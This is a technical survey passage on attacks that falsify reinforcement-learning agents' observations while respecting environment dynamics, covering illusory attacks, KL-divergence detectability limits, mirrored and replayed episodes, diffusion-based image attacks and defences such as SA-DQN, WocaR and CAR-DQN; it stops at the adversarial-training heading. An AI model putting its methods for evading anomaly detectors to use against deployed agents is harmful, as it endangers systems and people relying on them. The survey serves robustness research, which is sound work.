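# Why existing defences for learned agents fail against false observations that respect the environment's dynamics

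## Learned agents and attacks on what they observe

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. An attacker can make the agent fail by falsifying what it observes. Most defences assume that each false observation will be close to the true one, and they give little protection when the false observations form a sequence that the real environment could have produced. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found this on four simulated control tasks. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar results using a related attack on agents whose observations are images.

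### The agent and its environment

CartPole, a balancing task from the software library Gymnasium, is small enough to show every part of the set-up. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge with no motor, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. If neither happens, Gymnasium stops the episode after 500 steps.

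The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states. In CartPole a state *s* is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole.
- a set of actions. CartPole has two, a push to the left and a push to the right.
- a transition rule *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the next state is *s′* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In CartPole this is simulated mechanics, and chance enters only at the start, when the simulator draws each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05.
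- a reward for each step. CartPole pays +1 per step, including the last.
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a cart at a given position and speed, with a pole at a given angle and angular speed, moves the same way next however it reached that state.

The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Test results usually give the undiscounted sum, which in CartPole is the number of steps before the episode ends, up to a maximum of 500. A policy's clean return is its return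 when nobody attacks it.

### One step of an attack

An observation attack takes place after training, when the policy π of the victim (the agent under attack) is fixed. At each step, the environment is in a true state *s*. The attacker reads *s* and picks an observation *o* to show the victim instead. The victim receives only *o* and draws its action *a* from π(· | *o*), as it would if *o* were true. The environment then draws its next true state from *p*(· | *s*, *a*), which depends on the true state *s* and an action chosen in response to *o*.

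Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees to the right. A good policy pushes the cart right, to bring it back under the pole. If the attacker shows a pole leaning 3 degrees to the left, the policy pushes left and the real pole tips further right. The next step starts from this worse state, and a few more wrong pushes end the episode. In contrast, an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding of errors along a trajectory as a recurring difference between attacks on agents and attacks in supervised learning.

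Attackers can also interfere at other points. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself as targets, and describe attacks on observations as among the most studied. An attack on actions leaves the victim's observations correct but changes the push before it reaches the cart. Attacks on rewards mostly happen during training and teach the agent the wrong goal. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that once the policy is fixed, the reward function has no direct effect on how well it performs.

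Attacks on the dynamics are the easiest to confuse with attacks on observations. The attacker changes the transition rule, such as by making the pole heavier, but the agent still observes the true state. A related kind of attack, the subject of *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025), alters the environment's actual state, which the agent then observes correctly. The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to worst-case dynamics, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with robustness to false observations. A policy that can handle a heavier pole may still fail when it receives a false pole position.

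### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the standard formal model of observation attacks. To the five items above, the model adds a set B(*s*) for every state *s*, containing the observations that the attacker may show in place of *s*. The attacker is a function ν that picks an observation ν(*s*) from B(*s*). The victim chooses its action *a* according to π(*a* | ν(*s*)), but the environment still moves from the true *s*.

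For a victim whose policy is fixed, the worst possible attacker is well defined. The victim's expected return from state *s* under that attacker, V(*s*), satisfies

V(*s*) = min over *o* in B(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *o*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)],

where R is the reward. In words: in each state the attacker looks for the permitted observation whose resulting action gives the lowest sum of immediate reward and future return, on the understanding that the attack continues. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated application of this equation converges on the right values. The minimum runs over B(*s*) and nothing else. No term in the equation relates *o* to what the victim observed one step earlier, so the attacker is free to show a cart that leaps about, provided each leap stays inside the permitted set.

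Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is a fixed function of the current state, which was true of many attacks at the time, and leave attackers with memory to future work. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead let the attacker use the whole history of observations and actions, so it can make each false observation consistent with the previous one.

The victim's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the best policy for the unattacked task earns no reward once an attacker disguises the states as one another, whereas a policy that acts at random earns the same reward as before. They also prove that in some state-adversarial problems a randomising policy achieves returns that no deterministic policy can match in every state, and that there may be no single best policy, because protection in one state can reduce the return in another. Neither difficulty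 arises in an ordinary Markov decision process.

The partially observable Markov decision process is an older model for agents that do not observe the full state. In it, observations follow fixed probabilities given the state. Zhang and colleagues argue that this model cannot describe a worst-case attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that an equivalent partially observable process exists for any given attacker, though its hidden state has to record the entire history of states, actions and observations. The two claims are compatible because fixed probabilities can describe any one attacker, but the victim does not know during training which attacker it will meet.

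### Why the permitted set is usually small

The practice of keeping false inputs close to true ones comes from image classification. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives two common forms of the attacker's problem in that field. In one, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image *x* that alters the classifier's output. In the other, the attacker looks for the altered image *x′* that disturbs the output most while keeping ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ B, where the bars denote a distance and B is the perturbation budget. The bound is meant to keep a person from noticing the change, and distance between pixel values is a convenient proxy for how noticeable it is.

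Schott and colleagues recount that researchers showed in 2017 that the same attacks work on game-playing agents. These attacks kept the same bound, which in the state-adversarial model usually makes B(*s*) the set of all observations within distance B of *s*. An attack with no other limit is called a norm-bounded attack. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers working on images commonly cap the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), while those working on physical quantities such as positions and speeds often use straight-line distance (the L2 norm). Some attacks limit the change at each step, and others limit the total change over a whole episode.

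The paper that introduced the state-adversarial model gives a second reason for a limit, which is that the problem can become trivial without one. It suggests restricting false observations to a set of neighbouring states, such as the range of a sensor's measurement error, within which a reading is wrong but still meaningful. In its example, a car plans its route from a satellite position that is slightly off and hits a wall as a result.

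That reasoning suits a faulty sensor, but it is less convincing for an attacker who controls the sensor's output, because the device's error range does not limit what the attacker can write there. The argument from invisibility is also weaker for observations that are not images, such as CartPole's, which consist of four numbers. Even where a person can watch, a small change at each step can still produce an unnatural-looking sequence. Franzmeyer and colleagues show a norm-bounded attack on CartPole in which the cart visibly jumps sideways, which no real cart does.

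### What the attacker knows and what the victim can check

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and powers. Most papers on observation attacks assume a strong attacker. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can practise in a clean copy of the environment, knows the victim's policy and every defence around it, and reads the true state in real time. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the environment's transition rule and can train against a victim that no longer learns. Such strong assumptions make sense for testing a defence, because a defence that works only when the attacker doesn't know about it offers little assurance.

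An attacker doesn't need all of this knowledge. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can still learn an attack by reinforcement learning, with the victim's losses as reward. The live reading of the true state is a more demanding assumption. Someone sitting between the sensor and the policy already has that reading, but someone who can only stick a pattern on a road sign does not. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite precedents for the stronger position: intruders who fed recorded footage to surveillance cameras, and the Stuxnet attack, in which an industrial control panel received recorded input.

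The basic model lets the attacker rewrite the entire observation. A victim that received its rewards while deployed could treat a sudden fall in them as a warning, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it receives no separate reward signal. The victim can therefore estimate its success only from its record of actions and observations, and the attacker controls the observations. The researchers add that rewards in many tasks are rare or late anyway. In CartPole, where every step gives the same reward of +1, a victim that did receive its rewards would learn nothing from them until the pole had fallen.

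### Scoring the damage

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks. An unattacked agent earns 500 in CartPole and about −189 in Pendulum, and both are good results. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who use these and two other tasks, therefore convert the damage into an adversary score, which is the drop in the victim's return, scaled by its clean return and by the best result that any attacker obtained, in per cent. A higher score is worse for the victim. Several of their attacks cut an undefended CartPole agent's return from 500 to about 9, close to the largest drop any attack could cause.

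The score is defined in words, without a formula, and the plainest reading of the definition does not reproduce the published figures. On that reading, an attack that does more harm than all its rivals should score 100. At the larger budget, one norm-bounded attack does the most harm, or comes within a fraction of a point of it, on all four tasks, yet its published average is 87. Scores from the same table are probably still comparable, but a score of 60 may not mean that the victim lost 60 per cent of its return.

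A more general problem is that the score measures only how much return a policy loses under attack, so a policy that performs poorly to begin with can still score well. For example, a CartPole agent might earn 500 unattacked and 250 under attack, while a blind policy, which ignores its observations and follows a fixed plan of pushes, earns 30 in both conditions. Relative to its unattacked return, the first agent loses half and the blind policy loses nothing, yet the first agent is much better at balancing the pole in both conditions. The random policy in the three-state example is immune in the same way, because it also ignores its observations.

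An adversary score should appear beside the victim's clean return, especially when the victim has a defence that changed its training or adds noise to its input. Franzmeyer and colleagues report clean returns only for the undefended victim, so readers can't tell how much each defence had reduced the return before any attack began.

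## What it means for false observations to respect the dynamics

In a dynamics-consistent attack, each false observation has to be a plausible successor of the one shown before it, given the action the victim took in between. A perturbation budget B instead limits the distance between each false observation and the true state at the same moment. The victim can check consistency if it remembers its previous observation and action, but it can't check the budget because it never receives the true state.

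### Close to the truth, or consistent with the past

Gymnasium's CartPole simulator advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, and each new position of the cart is the old position plus 0.02 times the old velocity. Suppose the real cart moves right at 0.5 units per second, from position 0.00 to 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.05, the most it can change each position reading, can show the cart at 0.05 and then at −0.04. The victim sees the cart move 0.09 units to the left, although its velocity implies a move of 0.01 to the right. A victim that remembers one step can detect the mismatch by subtracting the first position from the second. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, the 2022 workshop version of the paper by Franzmeyer and colleagues, starts from this weakness and argues that victims can trivially detect norm-bounded attacks.

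An attacker can also run a second copy of the simulator, feed it the victim's pushes, and show the victim the simulated pole instead of the real one. Every step the victim sees then obeys the mechanics exactly, but the simulated pole can drift far from the real one.

An attack can obey both limits, at least for a while. When two poles receive the same pushes, a difference between them normally grows, because an upright pole is unstable. For small angles, the simulator's equations imply that this gap soon doubles about every nine steps. If B is large enough to cover a 12-degree error in the angle and the accompanying errors in the other three numbers, the real pole falls before the gap reaches the limit. With a smaller budget, the attacker has to depart slightly from the mechanics at each step to keep the gap within the limit. The trained attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues combine the limits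 through a fixed budget and a penalty for inconsistency. At their smaller budget, 0.05 on a normalised scale, the attack still cut the return in CartPole from 500 to about 13.

### One step and several steps

Write *o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, … for the victim's observations and actions. If the environment is deterministic, with next state *f*(*s*, *a*), one-step consistency means

*o*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) at every step *t*.

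If chance plays a part, the equation becomes one between probabilities:

Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where the left side describes the observations under attack and the right side is the environment's own transition rule. A weaker version requires only that each step be possible, so that *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) > 0. A die that lands on six a hundred times in a row satisfies the weak version but not the equation.

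In practice, a victim has to tolerate small errors because it checks each step against a learned model of the environment. The detector in the 2023 version of the paper by Franzmeyer and colleagues uses a neural network *f̂* trained on clean episodes, and classifies an episode as attacked if ‖*f̂*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *o*ₜ₊₁‖ reaches a threshold at any step. An attacker can keep the error at each step below the threshold while the errors add up. For example, if the attacker adds 0.001 units of movement per step, then after 100 steps the cart appears 0.1 units away from where its velocity readings would have taken it. This error is easier to detect over many steps than over one.

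That is a reason to define n-step consistency, in which the next observation has the right probability given the last *n* observations and actions:

Pr(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, …, *o*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁, *a*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁) = *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The right side stays the same for every *n*, because in a Markov environment the next state doesn't depend on the earlier past. A larger *n* is a stricter requirement, and *n* = 1 is the one-step version. But in a deterministic environment without tolerances, a larger *n* adds nothing, because if every single step is exactly right, so is the whole chain.

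When the dynamics are random, an attack can pass every short check and still contain a long-range correlation. Suppose CartPole had a gust of wind at each step, equally likely to come from the left or the right, and the victim could observe it. The attacker shows ten random gusts, then repeats that sequence. Given the previous nine gusts, the next is still equally likely to come from either side, so the attack passes the check for *n* = 9. With *n* = 10, the victim can predict every gust after the first ten. In a real sequence of twenty gusts, the second half matches the first with probability 1/1,024, so an alarm for that pattern would catch every such attack and almost never go off by mistake.

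### Detectability over a whole episode

Checks of a fixed length can miss longer patterns, and none of them cover the first observation, which has no predecessor. The 2024 version of the paper, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, therefore compares entire episodes. Let ρ(τ) be the probability that the victim experiences the sequence of observations and actions τ when nobody attacks, and ρ_ν(τ) the probability of the same sequence under attacker ν. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

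KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = Σ_τ ρ(τ) log [ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ)].

The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely a sequence is without the attack than with it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over clean episodes, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Franzmeyer and colleagues define an ε-illusory attack as the attack that lowers the victim's return most while keeping KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε. They take the measure from research on steganography, which is the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data.

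The victim's action probabilities cancel out of the ratio, since the victim responds to a given history in the same way whether or not it is false. The ratio then depends only on the probability of the first observation and of each later one given everything before it. The KL divergence of an episode is therefore a sum of one term per step.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that lasts a single step. The task starts in state X with probability 1/3 or in state Y with probability 2/3, and the victim has to pick the action that suits the state. Its expected return is 1 when nobody attacks. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state and brings the return down to 0, but the victim now observes X in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. The KL divergence is

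(1/3) log(1/2) + (2/3) log 2 ≈ 0.23.

A more careful attacker lies whenever the true state is X and half the time when it is Y. The victim then observes X in exactly one third of episodes, the divergence is zero, and the expected return is 1/6. This attacker gives up some damage to avoid detection. Since this task has no transitions, both attackers pass any check on transitions, and they can be distinguished only by comparing whole distributions.

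### What the best detector could do

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm in a clean episode, with probability α, or miss an attacked one, with probability β. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector computes the ratio ρ(τ)/ρ_ν(τ) for the observed episode and raises the alarm if the ratio is too low. Even this detector, which knows the attacker's strategy exactly, can't escape the inequality

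α log [α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log [(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν).

If the victim accepts false alarms in 5% of clean episodes and ε = 0.01, the inequality implies that no detector can catch more than about 9% of attacked episodes. This limit rises to about 21% for ε = 0.1 and 71% for ε = 1.

When the divergence is zero, the inequality gives α + β = 1, so the detector does no better than raising alarms at random. A detector that raises the alarm in 3% of clean episodes also raises it in 3% of attacked ones, which is close to what Franzmeyer and colleagues measured.

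These ceilings apply to a single episode. Divergences of independent episodes add up, so ten episodes with a divergence of 0.1 each have a joint divergence of 1, and the ceiling for a detector that examines all ten together rises to 71%. The total stays at zero only if every episode's divergence is zero, so an attacker who doesn't know how long the victim will keep watching can't treat any positive ε as safe.

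The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) averages over clean episodes, so rare but obvious falsehoods in attacked episodes barely affect it. If an attacker leaves 90% of episodes alone and shows obvious nonsense in the other 10%, the divergence is only −log 0.9, about 0.11. A small ε therefore limits how often a detector can succeed on average, but it doesn't guarantee one-step consistency, and some individual episodes may look impossible.

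The divergence is also hard to measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of standard estimates shrinks only in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. For one CartPole observation, with d = 4, halving the error takes four times as many samples. If a hundred-step episode counts as a single point with 400 dimensions, it takes about 2¹⁰¹ times as many.

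Their training procedure therefore replaces the divergence with the average of ‖*o*ₜ − *f*(*o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)‖² over the last 50 steps. This is a reasonable substitute because, if each transition included Gaussian noise with variance σ², each deviation would add exactly its square divided by 2σ² to the divergence. But it checks only one step at a time, leaves out the first observation, and averages deviations that the true divergence would add up. CartPole also has no noise after the start, so an attack that always violates the mechanics, even slightly, has infinite divergence under a literal reading of the formula. The trained attacks are best described as approximately one-step consistent, and their low detectability over whole episodes needs to be tested because it doesn't follow from the definition.

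### The mirrored episode

A perfect illusory attack has zero divergence but still shows the victim false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues construct one for CartPole without any training. CartPole draws each of its four starting numbers from a range symmetric around zero. The attacker reverses the sign of all four, so a pole leaning slightly to the right appears to lean to the left. From then on, the attacker applies the environment's transition rule to the previous false observation and the victim's latest push to compute each new observation, without using the real cart's state.

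The victim sees an ordinary episode and balances the imaginary pole well. Because its pushes suit that pole, the real one falls after about 30 steps on average. The divergence is zero because the reversed start is exactly as likely as the original and every later observation follows the correct mechanics.

This is a hard case for any definition based on distance, since the shown pole and the real one end up far apart. After the first step, the attacker makes no effort to do harm, and the pole's instability causes the rest of the damage. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the same construction lowered the return only from about 958 to 679. The 2023 version of the paper suggests that the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes. A perfect illusion is undetectable by definition, but the amount of damage it does depends on the environment. The victim's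 policy can respond only to the illusion, which limits the return any policy can achieve. Some environments allow no perfect illusion.

The idea doesn't depend on symmetry. An attacker could simulate an episode from a random start unrelated to the real one, and the victim's observations would still have the clean distribution. Reversing the start has the practical advantage that the two poles begin on opposite sides.

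Only the end of the episode can reveal the attack to the victim. CartPole ends the episode when the real pole falls, while the imaginary pole is still upright. A victim that notices the end of an episode, and knows that episodes should last 500 steps, has evidence of an attack. This evidence comes too late to prevent the damage in that episode, but it would be useful over several episodes. The divergence is zero only if the sequence τ excludes the moment the episode ends.

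### A replayed recording

The precedents for such attacks, looped camera footage and the recorded input in the Stuxnet attack, are simpler because they replay a recording rather than simulate a reaction to the victim. A recording respects the dynamics only if it stays consistent with what the viewer does. A guard watching an empty corridor does nothing that would change the picture, so yesterday's footage is a plausible continuation. A CartPole agent, however, acts at every step. If the recording contains a push to the right and the victim pushes left, the next frame shows the cart moving the wrong way, and the replay fails the one-step check.

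The replay passes if the victim happens to repeat the recorded actions. This can plausibly happen if the attacker recorded the same victim in a clean episode and the victim's policy is deterministic and depends only on the current observation. The victim then responds to each recorded observation with the recorded action, which fits the next recorded observation, so every step is consistent without the attacker needing a simulator.

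Using the same recording every day would still reveal the attack, because real episodes almost never start from the same four numbers twice. The attacker can remove this clue too by choosing at random from a large library of recordings for each episode. Some randomness in the policy's actions gives partial protection, because they soon differ from the recorded ones, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who simulates the response to each action.

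### Consistency in images

In CartPole, nearly any four small numbers describe a possible cart and pole, but almost no arrangement of pixels is an image that a given video game or driving simulator could produce. Sun and colleagues therefore begin with the set of valid states, those that some policy could reach from the start of the task. They compare each false image with the nearest valid state and define four properties. In the table, *k* is the number of past observations considered, and δ₁ and δ₂ are thresholds.

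| Property | Requirement | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The false image lies within distance δ₁ of some valid state | None: it concerns one image at a time |
| Semantics-changing | The valid state nearest to the false image differs from the true state | None: it concerns the content of the lie |
| History-aligned | That nearest valid state has a probability above zero, given the last *k* observations | The weak version of *k*-step consistency, in which each step need only be possible |
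| Trajectory-faithful | The distances ‖*o*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ‖ over the last *k* steps add up to at most δ₂ | A perturbation budget for *k* steps together |

None of the four bounds KL divergence, because none compares how often different sequences occur. An attack that always showed the agent an unusually lucky but possible game would still count as history-aligned.

The definition of a semantics-changing state is broader than the name suggests. Sun and colleagues intend it to cover changes that matter for the decision, such as a missing pedestrian, but their formula requires only that the valid state nearest the false observation differ from the true state. In CartPole, where valid states form a continuum, shifting the pole's angle by a thousandth of a degree would qualify.

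The SHIFT attack has two variants, both using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. In the paper's example, a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT-O generates the next image from the true history but removes the pedestrian. The rest of the scene stays accurate, but a watchful victim could notice that the pedestrian has suddenly vanished. SHIFT-I generates the next image from the victim's own false history and shows the car already past the crosswalk. The false images are consistent from frame to frame, as in the mirrored CartPole episode, but a single true image would expose the deception.

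SHIFT-I also departs from one-step consistency by withholding the victim's latest action from the image generator, to give the generator more freedom to produce images that would follow a different action. The next image may then be a possible successor to the last one, but not given the action the victim took. If a driver brakes and the next frame fits acceleration, a check can detect the mismatch only if it includes the action. The definition of history alignment has the same gap, because its history contains observations and the victim's policy but not the actions taken.

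Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma in which current attacks on images achieve only two of three properties: changing the semantics, aligning with the history and staying faithful to the true trajectory. SHIFT-O gives up some alignment, SHIFT-I gives up faithfulness, and norm-bounded attacks with small budgets don't change the semantics. Sun and colleagues base this on a comparison of existing methods and leave open whether a better attack could combine all three. The combination is logically possible, because a consistent CartPole attack that stays within its budget meets all three definitions.

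Their measurements also capture consistency less well than their definitions do. Since the probabilities in the definition of alignment are hard to compute, Sun and colleagues instead measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between successive false images, roughly the effort of moving the pixels of one picture to form the next. A low distance means that the picture changes little, so a frozen image would get a perfect score even if the victim were driving at full speed.

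### Smooth errors and tilted pictures

Two other kinds of attack produce sequences that look orderly without following the dynamics. One is the temporally coupled attack, which Sun and colleagues credit to Liang and colleagues. It takes two consecutive steps into account but keeps a norm bound. If *e*ₜ = *o*ₜ − *s*ₜ is the error at step *t*, the attacker has to limit both the error, ‖*e*ₜ‖, and its change from one step to the next, ‖*e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ‖. This rules out the leaping cart from the start of this section.

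A constant error can still violate the mechanics. Suppose the attacker adds 2 degrees to the pole's angle at every step. The error never changes, so it satisfies any limit on coupling, but the victim observes a pole that leans 2 degrees further than the real one and tips no faster. Adding a constant to the cart's position is consistent with the mechanics, because CartPole's mechanics are the same everywhere on the track. Conversely, the mirrored episode is exactly consistent, but its error grows faster and faster until the real pole falls. The coupling limit applies to the attacker's error, which the victim can't observe, and doesn't use the environment's transition rule.

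Korkmaz's attacks rotate or shift the entire image. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, the view from a car tilts by 3 degrees. Such a change can be large in pixel distance, so these attacks fall outside the usual budget. Sun and colleagues still count them as history-aligned, arguing that such simple transformations change what stands out visually but not the task-specific content. But the tilt attack fails the stricter definitions at the first frame, because a simulator with a level camera never produces a tilted picture. Its transition rule also gives zero probability to a move from one tilted picture to another. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how noticeable an attack is over the whole trajectory, and they point out that Korkmaz instead measures this for each state, by its effect inside the victim's network.

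### How the definition changed

Results for "illusory attacks" refer to different things in different versions of the paper. In its 2022 workshop abstract, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* describes attacks consistent with the victim's "world model" (its expectations of how the environment responds to its actions). It concludes that agents must seek "realism feedback" to be robust.

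By 2023, Franzmeyer and colleagues had separated perfect illusory attacks from a trained kind that pays for inconsistency. At each step the trained attacker's reward was

−*r*ₜ − λ‖*o*ₜ − *f*(*o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)‖∞,

where *r*ₜ is the victim's reward and λ sets the price of a violation. Values of λ between 1 and 1,000 gave similar results. Below that range the attacker ignored the dynamics, and above it the attacker showed the truth. The researchers acknowledged that a detector looking at several steps could in principle catch these attacks. They also kept the idea of feedback from the workshop version and gave it a definition, as a part of the observation that the attacker can't alter.

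The 2024 ICLR version replaced the penalty with the bound on KL divergence. ε is now a limit on detectability, and training adjusts λ automatically, raising it whenever the estimated violation exceeds ε. The estimate is still a one-step error, so the theory changed more than the attack did. The recommendations also shifted towards better anomaly detectors and defences at the hardware and system levels.

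Later work has used the name more loosely. *CIVA* (2026) describes attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, including one labelled "Illusory". That attack changes one frame at a time within a fixed pixel budget and is penalised for distance from a predicted clean frame. The formula does not specify whether the prediction starts from the true frames or from the false ones already shown. If it starts from the true frames, the penalty pulls each observation back towards the truth, and the attack is close to an ordinary norm-bounded one. A defence that withstands it has not necessarily been tested against the kind of imaginary episode that fools the CartPole agent.

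## What existing defences assume and guarantee

Each defence against observation attacks assumes that the false observation lies in a permitted set B(*s*), usually a ball of radius B around the true state *s*. Nakanishi and colleagues used an L∞ ball in 2025 and noted that most related research does too. Many defences work well against attacks inside the ball, and some have proven guarantees there.

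Most of the methods below use a Q-function, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values. A DQN agent normally acts greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated value for whatever observation it receives.

### Regularisation: acting alike in nearby states

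Zhang and colleagues published a defence alongside their state-adversarial model in 2020. It adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the ordinary training loss. In SA-DQN, the version for DQN agents, the training algorithm finds the best action *a*\* at each true state *s* in a batch of experience. It then searches B(*s*) for the observation *o* that most favours some other action. The penalty for that state is

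max over *o* in B(*s*) of [ max over *a* ≠ *a*\* of Q(*o*, *a*) − Q(*o*, *a*\*) ],

but never less than −*c*, where *c* is a small positive constant. A positive value means that the attacker can change the victim's action. Once *a*\* leads by at least *c* everywhere in the ball, the penalty has no further effect.

SA-PPO applies the same idea to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains policies that draw their actions at random, here from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ comes from a neural network. SA-PPO adds a penalty for the largest shift in the mean action that the attacker can cause. The penalty is half the largest value of (μ(*o*) − μ(*s*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(*o*) − μ(*s*)) over all *o* in the ball, where Σ is the covariance of the distribution.

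Zhang and colleagues justify these penalties with a theorem. For a fixed policy π, the strongest attacker within the permitted set lowers the expected return by at most

α · max over *s* and *o* in B(*s*) of D(π(· | *s*), π(· | *o*)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max.

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005 in every state. The bound justifies keeping D small, but it rarely gives a useful figure for the return under attack.

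There are two ways to search the ball. A gradient search follows the slope of the network's output towards a harmful observation, but it can miss the worst one. Convex relaxation calculates outer bounds on the network's output across the whole ball. These bounds are usually wider than the true range of outputs, but they always contain it, so they can certify that an action won't change. With B = 1/255, one brightness level per pixel, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in the video game Pong. Under attack, an ordinary DQN agent's score fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, while SA-DQN still scored 21. In RoadRunner, a more complex game, the method certified only 47.5% of actions.

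Similar actions may still not be enough. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without an attack, but on the dangerous route even a slight deviation can be fatal. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), therefore learns a second value function, written here as W:

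W(*s*, *a*) = E[ *r* + γ min over *a′* in A(*s′*) of W(*s′*, *a′*) ].

A(*s′*) is the set of actions that the attacker can induce in the next state *s′* by showing a permitted observation. Liang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the policy's worst-case value. In practice they use convex relaxation to find a set that contains A(*s′*), which makes the estimate more pessimistic. Training then favours actions with high values of both Q and W. It also applies a smoothness penalty, strongest where the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong.

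In the game BankHeist with B = 3/255, WocaR scored 754 under the strongest attack tested, and SA-DQN scored 489. Without an attack, WocaR scored 1,220, compared with 1,308 for an undefended agent. WocaR took about 18 hours to train, roughly half as long as SA-DQN did.

An agent can score well under attack by ignoring its observations. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) attacked WocaR in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Under the strongest attack, its score rose from 12.3 to 21.6 when they increased the budget B from 3/255 to 15/255. At the larger budget the agent moved forward whatever it observed, which earns about 21 points in this game.

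A third method starts from a stronger assumption. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that the attacker can't change which action is best:

argmaxₐ Q\*(*o*, *a*) = argmaxₐ Q\*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and every *o* in B(*s*),

where Q\* gives the values under the best policy for the unattacked task. On this assumption, they prove that this policy is also the best one against the strongest attacker, so robustness needn't cost any clean return. They also show that violations occur only within distance B of states where two actions tie or where Q\* jumps. Such states are rare in complex tasks if B is small, but a larger B brings more states within reach of a tie.

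If the best ordinary policy is already robust, the weakness of trained agents needs another explanation. Li and colleagues trace it to the fact that ordinary training minimises the average error of the Q-function. A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong at some observation near almost every state. Their method, CAR-DQN, targets the largest error instead:

max over *s*, *a* and *o* in B(*s*) of *d*(*s*, *a*) · | *r* + γ max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*o*, *a*) |,

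where *d*(*s*, *a*) measures how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. In RoadRunner with B = 1/255, CAR-DQN scored about 49,700 unattacked and 43,300 under a gradient attack, while SA-DQN, trained with the same kind of search, scored about 33,400 and 20,500. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to PPO.

### Adversarial training: practising against an attacker

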